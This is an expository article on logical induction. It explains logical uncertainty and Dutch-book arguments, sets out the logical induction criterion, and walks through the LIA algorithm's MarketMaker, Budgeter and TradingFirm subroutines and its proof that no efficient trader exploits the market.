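# Logical induction as an ideal of reasoning that a computable program can meet

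## What does it mean to define an ideal reasoner by a property a program can have?

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has neither proved nor disproved. The theory comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper states a condition on sequences of probabilities, called the logical induction criterion, then describes a computer program and proves that the program meets the criterion.

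Theories of ideal reasoning rarely set a standard that a program can meet. The best-known ideals, Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor and Marcus Hutter's agent AIXI, are particular reasoners that no computer can run, so a practical program can at most resemble them. The logical induction criterion is a property that a program can fully satisfy. However, Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and the good behaviour they prove arrives either slowly or only in the limit of infinite time.

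### Uncertainty about a known program

Suppose a computer has one input wire and one output wire, and an observer knows exactly which program it runs. The observer can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see. Or the program may need no input, but the observer has not done the calculation. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, such a program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even.

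Uncertainty about the coin is *empirical*, and the observer can resolve it only by looking. Uncertainty about the digit is *logical*. It concerns what follows from facts the observer already has, so thinking alone can resolve it. A laptop running a short program can find the 87,653rd digit in a moment. The same program can be given 10^100 as its target, but no known method could compute that digit on any computer that could be built.

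Most practical problems involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, describes an extreme case of logical uncertainty. An agent could be certain of a complete mathematical description of its universe and still be uncertain about most of what follows from it.

If a reasoner has no shortcut for computing the 10^100th digit of π, about 10% seems the right confidence that it is a 7, and a reasoner who was almost sure of some particular digit would need to explain why. But the ordinary laws of probability allow only 0% or 100% here, because the definition of π already determines the digit.

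### Why ordinary probability assumes omniscience

A formal theory is a set of axioms together with rules of inference so exact that a machine can check every step of a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A sentence is a theorem if it has a proof, and refutable if its negation has one. Kurt Gödel showed that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, some sentences are neither. But Peano arithmetic can always prove or refute a claim about what a program prints before it stops, because one can write out the program's run, step by step, as a proof. It therefore settles the 10^100th digit of π, whether or not anyone ever sees the proof.

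One law of probability is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), since B holds in every case where A does. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7". If B is true, it is a theorem, and a theorem follows from any statement, including A. P(B) must then be at least P(A), which is 1. If B is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1, so P(B) must be 0. The reasoner therefore has to assign B whichever of 0 or 1 is correct. It also has to assign probability 1 to every other theorem, however long the shortest proof. Philosophers call the assumption that a reasoner can do this *logical omniscience*, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

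An assignment of probabilities to sentences is *coherent* when it obeys the laws of probability and gives every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. Coherence leaves freedom only in the probabilities of undecided sentences.

No computer could do this, however long it ran, as Garriga Alonso (2018) noted in a talk also titled *Logical Induction*. If a program could return a coherent probability for any sentence of arithmetic, to any precision requested, we could use it to separate all the theorems from all the refutable sentences by checking whether each answer was nearer to 1 or to 0. Undecided sentences could fall on either side. But it is a standard result of computability theory that no program can separate them for Peano arithmetic. So no program can be the reasoner that the laws of probability, read this way, describe.

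One way to repair the rule is to apply P(A) ≤ P(B) only after someone has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking proposed a version of this in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the relaxed rule gives no guidance before the proof, when a mathematician suspects a connection but cannot establish it and probabilities would be useful.

### Dutch books

The classic argument for coherence is about betting, and it also suggests where to relax the standard. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti treated a degree of belief as a price. Someone with belief 0.7 in rain will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that are each acceptable at the bettor's own prices but together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to an entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives the example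 of a person with belief 0.51 in a sentence and 0.51 in its negation, who pays $1.02 for a ticket on each and is certain to collect exactly $1.

In general, anyone whose prices break the laws of probability is open to such a loss. A longer entry in the same encyclopedia, also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, shows that whether obeying the laws prevents the loss depends on which truths they assign probability 1. If these are only the tautologies of propositional logic, which a truth table can verify, then a person can obey every law and still lose for certain by betting against a logical truth that a truth table can't verify.

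For example, suppose a reasoner charges 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the 10^100th digit of π is a 7, and the digit is in fact a 7. A bookie who knows this buys the ticket and collects $1. The reasoner's loss was certain, since the digit could not have been anything else. To be safe from every possible bookie, a reasoner must therefore know every logical fact that any bookie might know, which is omniscience again.

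Philosophers dispute how much Dutch books prove. A person can decline to bet, and Alan Hájek has pointed out that incoherent prices expose their owner to sure gains as well as sure losses, since someone might offer the opposite bets. Hájek repairs the argument by assuming that the person takes every bet that is either fair or favourable. For defining good reasoning about mathematics, the money is perhaps less important than the flaw it reveals, since a betting strategy that keeps winning exploits a regularity that the reasoner's probabilities don't reflect.

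It then matters how hard that regularity was to find. A bookie may need, in the encyclopedia's words, "knowledge of some very complicated logical truth" to make the book, and it seems unreasonable to fault a limited reasoner for losing to a bookie with unlimited computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limit the bookies. They require, roughly, that no betting strategy that a reasonably fast program can generate makes unlimited profit at limited risk.

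### Computable, limit-computable and uncomputable

Three terms from the theory of computation describe how far an ideal is from anything a machine can do. Their definitions here follow *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a recent extension of Hutter's theory.

A function is *computable* if some program takes any input, runs for a finite time and returns the correct value. It is *limit-computable* if some program produces an endless series of guesses that converge on the correct value. The program need not indicate when its guesses are close. A limit-computable function can also be *uncomputable*, meaning not computable, and in that case no program can reliably indicate when the guesses are close.

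Deciding whether a given program will ever stop (the halting problem) is an example of both. No program can do this correctly in every case. But a machine can guess "it never stops", run the given program, and change its guess to "it stops" if that happens. The guess changes at most once and ends up correct. Someone who still sees "it never stops" after a billion years cannot tell whether the guess is final.

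Some limit-computable quantities are also *lower semicomputable*, which means that a program can approximate them with guesses that never fall. Each guess is then a lower bound on the true value, but the program still can't estimate how far the guess is from that value.

### Ideals given as objects

One way to define ideal reasoning is to name a particular reasoner and present it as the standard. Solomonoff did this in the 1960s for the task of predicting the next symbol in a sequence. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. A given program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs are much likelier than long ones. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the resulting probability that the output begins with the string x as

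M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

The predicted probability that symbol a follows x is M(xa)/M(x). If any computable process, random or not, generates the sequence, these predictions converge rapidly on the true probabilities. However, M is uncomputable. A program can approach M(x) from below by running more candidate programs for longer, but the exact value depends on what every program would eventually print, so this ideal too assumes a kind of logical omniscience.

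AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, extends this predictor to an agent that acts and receives rewards. In each cycle it considers every program that could be generating its observations, weights each by 2^(−ℓ) as before, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), states that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with those weights, although AIXI does not collect the highest reward in every environment. AIXI is also uncomputable, so it is outside the class of environments it can consider.

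These definitions still depend on a choice of universal computer, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Each choice gives a slightly different predictor and a different AIXI. Once that choice is made, the definition specifies one reasoner, which an actual program can only approximate. Hutter describes AIXI as a "gold standard" for practical programs to aim at.

No program that approximates Solomonoff's predictor can stay within even 0.25 of its probabilities on every sequence. For any computable predictor of sequences of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit whichever one the predictor considers less likely, or a 0 if it considers them equally likely. This sequence is computable, so Solomonoff's predictor eventually gives each correct bit a probability near 1, while the computable predictor never gives it more than one half.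 A program may do well on the sequences that occur in practice, but showing this takes a separate argument, which the definition of the ideal does not provide.

### Ideals given as criteria

The alternative is to state a property and count as ideal any reasoner that has it. Coherence is an ideal of this kind, since many assignments of probability are coherent. But the sorting argument showed that no program can compute one, so an ideal stated as a property may still be one that no program can meet. The logical induction criterion is *satisfiable*, which here means that at least one computable program provably meets it. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm for only two requirements, that it be computable and that no feasible betting strategy be able to exploit it, and they derive ten further desirable properties from the criterion. Genewein and colleagues list logical induction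 among the alternative frameworks motivated by the limitations of AIXI.

In software engineering, a specification describes which behaviours are acceptable, and a program that meets it is said to *refine* it. More generally, *A Theory of Lazy Imperative Timing* (2018) describes one description as refining another when any behaviour that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The instructions "set x to y + 1" and "set x to y + 2" both refine the specification "x must end up greater than y". The specification leaves the choice open, and a programmer narrows it in stages until what remains is code. *Meanings as programs* (Meyer and Weber, 2025) reduces the idea to elementary set theory, basing refinement on the subset relation.

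By this definition, code cannot refine a specification that no program satisfies. If it did, everything the code does would be acceptable under the specification, so the code would be a program that satisfies it. Working in stages does not help, because refinement is transitive, and code at the end of a chain of refinements would also refine the original specification. Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, call a specification useless if no concrete implementation can realise it.

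In the formal theory, a specification that permits no behaviour at all refines every other specification, because it never does anything unacceptable. *Theory of Programs* (2015) excludes such cases by reserving the word "implementation" for a *feasible* refinement, one in which every permitted starting state has at least one permitted result. This test is too lenient for ideals of reasoning. "Report whether the given program ever stops" passes because it has exactly one correct result for every input, yet no code can carry it out. The same is true of "Predict exactly as Solomonoff's predictor does". For code to refine an ideal, some program must meet it, and Garrabrant and colleagues supply one for theirs.

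How much this achieves depends on what the criterion guarantees, since a program may be able to meet a criterion only because the criterion is weak. The logical induction criterion applies to an infinite sequence of probabilities, but anyone who uses such a program stops it after finitely many days, so it matters which guarantees hold by a definite day and which hold only in the limit. The criterion also covers only a reasoner that assigns probabilities. Adding actions and rewards to Solomonoff's predictor produced AIXI, and it is a further question whether an agent that makes choices and is affected by their results can be defined by a property that a program can have.

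## What exactly does the logical induction criterion demand?

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to a given deductive process. Each of these terms has a technical meaning, and the strength of the criterion depends on how they are defined. The definitions and the two main examples below come from Garrabrant and colleagues.

### Proofs, prices and trades

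A *deductive process* is a computable procedure that publishes a finite list of sentences, adds to it day by day and never removes anything. Dₙ is the list on day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The process is like an official database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The reasoner sees the list grow and tries to assign good probabilities to sentences long before their proofs arrive.

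A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The list for day n gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ), a rational number from 0 to 1, which we read as the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. The daily lists separate what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more time. For example, most people know immediately that "1+1 is even" is true, but they have to count before judging the same claim about a long sum of ones, and a reasoner that has not yet counted still has a price for that claim.

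A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Anyone may buy or sell any number of shares, including fractions, at the listed price. A trader may also sell shares it does not own, in which case it collects the price now and owes $1 per share if φ is true.

A *trading strategy* for day n is a formula that turns prices into orders:

T = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ))

Each term means "buy ξᵢ shares of φᵢ at today's price", and a negative ξᵢ means a sale. For example, buying 3 shares of φ at 40 cents and selling 2 shares of ψ at 30 cents costs 60 cents overall, so the formula for this trade is 3φ − 2ψ − 0.60.

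The quantities ξᵢ can depend on any prices up to and including today's, as long as the dependence is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the order. Garrabrant and colleagues allow any expression that combines prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, or dividing by a quantity that is at least 1.

One of the paper's examples is a strategy that compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", which is true in exactly the same cases. Whatever φ means, the strategy buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, and the number of shares it trades of each equals the price difference in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5 cents. The two holdings cancel whether φ is true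 or false, so the trader keeps one cent.

A *trader* is an endless sequence of strategies, one for each day. It is *efficiently computable* if some program can write down the strategy for day n in a number of steps that never exceeds a fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. The program can therefore run for longer on later days. It writes each strategy as a formula in which that day's prices appear as symbols, so it does not have to calculate the prices.

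### When does a trader exploit a market?

To measure how well a trader is doing, we need to value its shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A *plausible world* on day n assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that obeys the rules of propositional logic for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. Early on, many plausible worlds are absurd. Propositional logic treats a general claim such as "every number has property F" as a single unit, so a plausible world can make that claim true and "3 has property F" false until the deductive process publishes something that connects them. Each new publication can rule out more worlds.

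In any one plausible world, every share is worth exactly $1 or $0, so the trader has a definite net worth there, equal to the value of its shares plus the cash it has received minus the cash it has paid. The trader *exploits* the market if these net worths, taken over every day n and every world plausible on day n, are bounded below but not above. This means that the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible gains have no limit.

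Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process first publishes the sentence on day 101. By the end of day 100, the trader has paid $50 for 100 shares. It is down $50 in the plausible worlds where the sentence is false and up $50 in those where it is true. On day 101, the worlds where the sentence is false are no longer plausible. The trader now has 101 shares that cost $50.50 and are worth $101 in every remaining world, and it gains another 50 cents each day after that. The trader exploits the market because its net worth never falls below −$50 and rises without limit.

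A trader can also exploit the market by buying sentences that the deductive process never publishes. Suppose Peano arithmetic can prove "φ or ψ" but can't prove or refute either sentence alone. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. At first, both sentences are false in some plausible worlds, so the trader might lose the whole $5. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is ahead by at least $5. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can exploit it by repeating the purchase indefinitely.

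### Why limit the trader's losses?

Without the limit on losses, every market would be exploitable. Suppose one trader buys a share each day in a sentence that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, and another trader sells one. On every day, the sentence is true in some plausible worlds and false in others. When the price is p, the buyer gains 1 − p in the worlds where the sentence is true, and the seller gains p in the worlds where it is false. These two gains add up to $1 a day whatever the prices are, so at least one trader's total possible gains must grow without limit. With the limit on losses, neither trader exploits a market that keeps the price at 50 cents, because each could also lose without limit.

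The limit also disqualifies some traders that profit from every deal they complete. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys 10 shares when the price is low and sells them when it is high, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. Each round makes money but risks more than the one before, and there is no upper bound on what the trader could lose. To count as an exploiter, it would have to keep its holdings small enough to limit its risk.

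### Why judge by today's plausible worlds?

If the criterion counted only the money from shares that have paid out, shares in undecidable sentences would never count, because they never pay out. A market could then price such a sentence at 20 cents and its negation at 30 cents for ever without penalty, although someone who buys both is certain to hold one winning share.

The definition could also have valued shares using everything the deductive process will *ever* publish. Shares in an unproved theorem would then be worth $1 from the start, and a trader could buy any number of them at no apparent risk. Under the actual definition, the trader bears the risk until the theorem is proved.

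Suppose, for example, that a program can easily generate a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, that the deductive process publishes φₙ only on day 2ⁿ, and that the market prices each theorem at 50 cents until then. A trader that buys a share of φₙ on every day n will eventually profit from each purchase. But by day 100 it has bought 100 shares, and only 6 of the theorems have been published. If nothing published so far rules out the other 94 all being false, they are all false in some plausible world, and the trader is down $44 in that world. This possible loss grows without limit, so the trader does not exploit the market.

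A more patient trader can do so by holding one share at a time. It buys φ₁ on day 1, and after each publication it buys the theorem for the current day. It never risks more than 50 cents, and its profits have no limit. But it makes its first five purchases on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth does not pay off until day 2^65,536. A market can therefore underprice these theorems for an extremely long time before this trader's profits become large.

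The definition also lets a program calculate the most that a trader could lose in any plausible world, by using a truth table to test a finite set of shares against the finite list Dₙ. No program can test in general whether a world agrees with every theorem of arithmetic. The algorithm in the next section has to check its traders' losses each day, so it needs a definition of net worth that a program can apply.

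### Why must strategies be continuous?

A market is computable, so the language of arithmetic can describe its prices. We can then use a method due to Gödel to write, for each day, a sentence χ that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents".

Suppose a trader buys one share of χ if its price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. Because χ is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents, every share the trader buys is worth $1 and every share it sells is worth nothing, so it gains at least 50 cents at any price. If it waits for the deductive process to settle each sentence before trading the next, it never has more than 50 cents at risk. If the criterion allowed such traders, they would exploit every market, and no market could meet it.

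The problem arises because the trader's order jumps from buying a whole share to selling one when the price rises from just below 50 cents to exactly 50 cents. A continuous trader has to make this change gradually. It could buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and vary the amount steadily in between, reaching zero at 50 cents. The market can then list 50 cents, and the trader will do nothing. More generally, if a continuous trader buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between.

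Garrabrant and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how precisely a trader can read the prices. The limit usually hinders a trader little, since the gradual change can be confined to an arbitrarily narrow range of prices. They also argue that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable if a market is to have accurate beliefs about itself, though it need not be continuity. For example, instead of the prices, traders might receive random truth values for sentences, drawn with the probabilities that the prices represent.

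### Why limit the trader's computing time?

Continuity is not enough if traders have unlimited time to compute. A market is the output of a program, so a trader could run that program, compute today's price for χ, and then submit a fixed order to buy or sell one share. The formula for that order has no jump because it doesn't include the price, and the trader has already made the jump in its own calculations. For every computable market, some computable trader would exploit it in this way. The last section used the same kind of argument against computable approximations to Solomonoff's predictor.

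A market that meets the criterion must therefore be harder to compute than its traders' strategies. If a program could calculate each day's price for χ in polynomial time, an efficiently computable trader could run it and exploit the market.

Some limit on the traders is therefore necessary, but it need not be polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because it is mathematically convenient. They note that a stricter limit, such as a number of steps proportional to n², would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. The market only has to correct mispricings that some permitted trader can detect, so it has less to correct when traders can detect fewer patterns.

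### How does this differ from a ban on Dutch books?

The criterion descends from Ramsey and de Finetti's demand that a reasoner be safe from every Dutch book. Only a logically omniscient reasoner can meet that demand, and philosophers had objected to it long before 2016. Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, considers a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

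In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells reached the difficulty through a puzzle about science. On the standard Bayesian account, evidence E confirms a theory T if P(T given E) is greater than P(T). If a scientist is already certain of E, these probabilities are equal, so evidence that everyone already accepts can't confirm a new theory. Yet physicists counted the known oddities of Mercury's orbit as strong support for Einstein's theory of gravity. One answer is that they had learned the logical fact that the theory accounts for the orbit, but a reasoner who obeyed all the laws of probability would have known this from the start.

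The philosopher David Corfield gives a mathematical version in the comments on *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016), an introduction to the theory for mathematicians. You have worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off, and you are 50% sure that it is right. You already know the area of a flat ring. A friend then points out that your formula gives this area when the height is zero. If you had put the chance that the formula was wrong but would still pass this test at 10%, your confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. You have learned something about what your formula implies without observing anything new about the world.

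Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker ban on Dutch books, hoping that a reasoner who was hard to exploit would also reason well. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, calls this idea the cornerstone of the framework.

Besides limiting the bookie's computing time, the criterion weakens the requirement by allowing any finite loss. A program can have a theorem written into it, so for any theorem that the market prices below $1 on some day, there is a fast trader that buys a share on that day. If this one profit counted as exploitation, the market would have to price every theorem at $1 from the first day, which is omniscience again. The reasoner in the last section did not violate the criterion by selling a bookie a 10-cent ticket on a digit of π. It would violate the criterion if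 it kept offering that price for ever, or if a fast program could keep finding new mistakes of the same kind at limited risk. The drawback is that the definition sets no limit on the size of a finite loss, so the total can be enormous.

The criterion is stricter than de Finetti's rule in another respect, because a trader can exploit a market without being certain of any gain, whereas a Dutch book has to win whatever happens. Suppose that the price of a sentence falls towards zero although the deductive process never refutes it. A trader buys one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, and the number of shares it holds grows without limit. The sentence may be false, in which case all the shares are worthless. But on every day the sentence is true in some plausible world, and the trader's wealth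 in those worlds grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. De Finetti's rule allows a price of zero here, since someone who buys a share for nothing isn't certain to gain.

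## How does a computable algorithm meet the criterion?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable market that meets the logical induction criterion. They do so by constructing one, called LIA. Each day, LIA's TradingFirm subroutine combines a growing list of efficiently computable traders into a single large trader, and a second subroutine, Budgeter, limits how much each trader can lose. A third, MarketMaker, then finds prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing.

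### MarketMaker

Suppose for now that there is only one trader and that MarketMaker receives the trader's strategy for day n before setting that day's prices. The strategy is a formula, so MarketMaker can calculate what the trader would order at any prices. MarketMaker needs prices at which the order makes no profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The strategy trades finitely many sentences, say k of them. A list of prices for these sentences is a point in a k-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. (MarketMaker gives every other sentence a price of 0.) For a price list V, let T[φ] be the number of shares of φ that the trader would order at those prices, with a negative number for a sale. Garrabrant and colleagues define a map that moves each price in the direction of the order:

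fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T[φ]))

The map raises the price of φ if the trader would buy φ and lowers it if the trader would sell. The maximum and minimum keep the result between 0 and 1. Adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but only the prices that the map leaves unchanged matter.

L. E. J. Brouwer proved that any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point in place. For example, when there is only one sentence to price, the map can't lower a price of 0 or raise a price of 1, so by continuity there must be some price that it neither raises nor lowers. Trading strategies are continuous, so fix is continuous too, and some price list V satisfies fix(V) = V.

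Suppose the trader buys shares of φ at these prices. The map then adds a positive number to the price of φ, yet the price stays the same, which is possible only if the price is already 1. The trader therefore pays $1 for shares worth at most $1. By the same reasoning, the trader sells only at a price of 0, so it receives nothing for shares on which it may owe $1 each. Neither buying nor selling can make a profit in any world, including worlds that break the rules of propositional logic.

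The argument fails without continuity. Given the last section's discontinuous trader, which trades on the self-referential sentence χ, the function fix moves every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to $0, so it leaves no price unchanged.

For a single event, the idea is older than logical induction. *Defensive forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) showed that a forecaster can stop a bettor with a continuous strategy from ever gaining, and *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys the methods that followed.

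### Finding the prices by brute force

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist but does not provide a way to find them. Applying fix repeatedly may not work. For example, the strategy from the last section buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the more expensive one, in amounts equal to the price difference. For this strategy, fix swaps the two prices. Prices of 40 and 50 cents become 50 and 40, then 40 and 50 again, and so on forever, although any pair of equal prices would be a solution.

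The solution may also be irrational, but a market can list only rational prices. If a trader orders ½ − p² shares of φ at price p, the only price that the function fix leaves unchanged is √½, or about 0.7071.

MarketMaker therefore accepts an approximate solution. On day n, it looks for prices at which the trader's gain is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. The limit is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and so on. MarketMaker tries every finite list of rational prices in a fixed order and stops at the first one that meets the limit. In the example with √½, a price of 0.7 leads the trader to buy a hundredth of a share, which gains 0.3 cents if φ is true. That gain is within the limit through day 8, when the limit is about 0.39 cents. From day 9, MarketMaker needs a closer fraction, such as 0.707.

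This search always ends. The trader's largest gain in any world changes continuously with the prices and is zero or less at the exact solution, so it is below 2⁻ⁿ everywhere in some small region around that solution. Every such region contains rational prices. Each test is also a finite calculation, because k sentences can be true or false in at most 2^k combinations.

Over all days, the trader gains less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is $1. MarketMaker can therefore stop any one trader from exploiting the market, as long as it receives the trader's formula first.

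### A market with one sentence

Suppose the market trades only one sentence, φ, and the only trader orders 0.6 − p shares at price p. It buys when the price is below 0.6 and sells when the price is above 0.6. Then fix(p) = p + (0.6 − p) = 0.6 for every p, so the market price is 0.6, which is the probability of φ implied by the trader's orders.

Now add a second trader, which orders 0.2 − p shares, and combine the two with weights ½ and ¼. The combined order is

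½(0.6 − p) + ¼(0.2 − p) = 0.35 − 0.75p

which is zero when p = 0.35/0.75, or about 0.467. This is an average of 0.6 and 0.2 in which 0.6 counts twice. At this price, the combination buys about 0.067 shares on behalf of one trader and sells the same number on behalf of the other, so it has nothing at stake overall. In effect, the two traders are betting against each other.

A trader that orders one share at any price would push the price to 1 if it were alone. It would then pay $1 for a share worth at most $1, so it could not profit. If it joins the other two traders with a weight of ⅛, the combined order becomes 0.475 − 0.75p, and the price settles at about 0.633.

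These are the exact solutions, but MarketMaker's search is much less precise on the first few days. With only the 0.6 trader present at weight ½, the largest possible gain at any price is 30 cents. The limit on day 1 is 50 cents, so MarketMaker would accept the first price it tried.

### Budgeter

Even if the combination cannot profit, one of its members still can. Suppose the deductive process refutes φ, but the same three traders keep trading as before. Their combined order is still zero at a price of 0.633, so MarketMaker accepts that price every day. The constant buyer loses 63 cents a day, and the 0.2 trader gains about 27 cents a day by selling 0.43 shares that are now worthless. The 0.2 trader is exploiting the market, but the combination makes no profit because the constant buyer's losses cancel the gains.

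Budgeter solves the problem by turning any trader into one that never loses more than a chosen whole number of dollars, b. For each plausible world, it adds b to the trader's net worth from earlier days to find how much money the trader has left. It then multiplies the whole of today's order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

1 / max(1, today's loss ÷ money left)

If no plausible world would take the trader over budget, this factor is 1 and the order goes through unchanged.

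For example, suppose a trader with a budget of $2 has bought 3 shares of φ at 50 cents each. In the worlds where φ is false, it has 50 cents of its budget left. It now orders 4 more shares at 50 cents each, which could lose it $2, four times what it has left. Budgeter multiplies the order by ¼, so the trader gets one share.

If the trader's original orders would ever have lost b or more in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter also cancels all its later orders. In the example, the original orders for 7 shares put $3.50 at risk, so the trader can never trade again on this budget, even if the deductive process publishes φ the next day and every share pays out. LIA makes up for this by including a separate copy of each trader for every possible budget. With a budget of $4, Budgeter would have left all the orders in the example unchanged. If there is a limit to a trader's losses, some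 copy has a budget above that limit and trades exactly as the original does.

Budgeter has to do this before MarketMaker sets the day's prices, so it must produce another continuous formula in which symbols stand for those prices. The operations that the criterion allows in a strategy are enough to write this formula. Budgeter again has only finitely many worlds to check, and it can find the plausible ones with a truth table.

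Budgeter is the only one of the three subroutines that uses the deductive process directly. MarketMaker applies the same test in every world, plausible or not. When the deductive process publishes φ, Budgeter stops considering the worlds in which φ is false. From then on, a trader that buys φ can't lose money on the purchase, so Budgeter never reduces that trader's new orders. Traders that keep selling φ for less than $1 lose money in every remaining world, and as their budgets run out, the price rises towards $1.

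The same mechanism corrects other prices. For example, it pushes the prices of φ and "not φ" toward adding up to $1, though no rule in LIA requires this. If φ costs 30 cents and "not φ" costs 40 cents, a trader that buys both is certain to profit, so Budgeter does not restrict it, and its orders push the two prices up.

### TradingFirm

To combine all efficiently computable traders, TradingFirm first lists them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. It imposes the limits because no program can decide in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time. On day n, it runs each program up to the paired limit for that day. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, TradingFirm uses it, and otherwise that entry places no order. Every entry on the list is therefore efficiently computable, and every efficiently computable trader appears at least once,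 paired with a limit that it meets.

On day n, TradingFirm adds up the orders of traders 1 to n, with a copy of each for every budget b = 1, 2, 3, …:

TradingFirm's order = Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × (the order of trader k on budget b)

The weights of trader k's copies add up to 2^(−k), so the first three traders on the list would have the weights ½, ¼ and ⅛ used in the one-sentence market, as long as no budget restricts them.

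A program can calculate the sum even though it covers infinitely many budgets. Since prices stay between 0 and 1, the program can compute an upper limit on what each trader could have lost by day n. Copies of a trader with budgets above that limit all place the same order, so TradingFirm adds their weights together and treats them as one copy.

The one-sentence market shows the effect of the budgets. Suppose the 0.6 trader joins on day 1, the 0.2 trader on day 2 and the constant buyer on day 3. Suppose also that the fourth trader on the list never trades and φ remains undecided. With exact solutions, the prices on the first three days are 0.6, 0.467 and 0.633. The constant buyer pays 63 cents for its share on day 3, so on day 4 its copy with a $1 budget has 37 cents left and can buy only part of a share. The price falls to about 0.601.

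### The proof that no efficient trader exploits LIA

On each day n, LIA runs TradingFirm, which uses the earlier prices to produce its order for that day as a formula. MarketMaker then finds prices for that day at which the order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. A program can finish each day's work because the work involves finitely many traders with time limits, finitely many different copies of each, finitely many worlds, and a search that always ends.

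Now suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploits LIA. The proof derives a contradiction in five steps.

1. The trader is on TradingFirm's list, at some number k. TradingFirm leaves out its orders from before day k, but there are only finitely many of these, so omitting them changes the trader's net worth by a limited amount. Its possible gains are still unlimited and its possible losses are still limited.
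2. Let b be a whole number of dollars greater than the most that this trader ever loses. Budgeter never changes the orders of the copy with budget b, so that copy also exploits the market.
3. Any other copy, with number k′ and budget b′, can lose at most b′ dollars. After weighting, this costs TradingFirm at most b′ × 2^(−k′−b′) dollars. These amounts add up to at most $2 over all the copies. On every day and in every plausible world, TradingFirm's net worth is therefore at least 2^(−k−b) times the net worth of the exploiting copy, minus $2.
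4. The exploiting copy's net worth is bounded below but not above. Multiplying it by a fixed positive number and subtracting $2 does not change this, so TradingFirm exploits the market too.
5. But MarketMaker set the prices so that TradingFirm's total gain is always less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $1. TradingFirm therefore does not exploit the market, which contradicts step 4.

So no efficiently computable trader exploits LIA, and LIA meets the criterion. (Steps 3 and 5 together also show that no copy can ever be ahead by more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.)

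The last section's trader, which exploits a market by running the market's own program, is no exception, because it can't meet a polynomial time limit. To find today's price by running LIA, it would have to run TradingFirm, which runs every trader on the list up to its time limit. If this trader were on the list, it would have to simulate its own run up to the limit and then do more work, so it would run out of time and TradingFirm would record no order.

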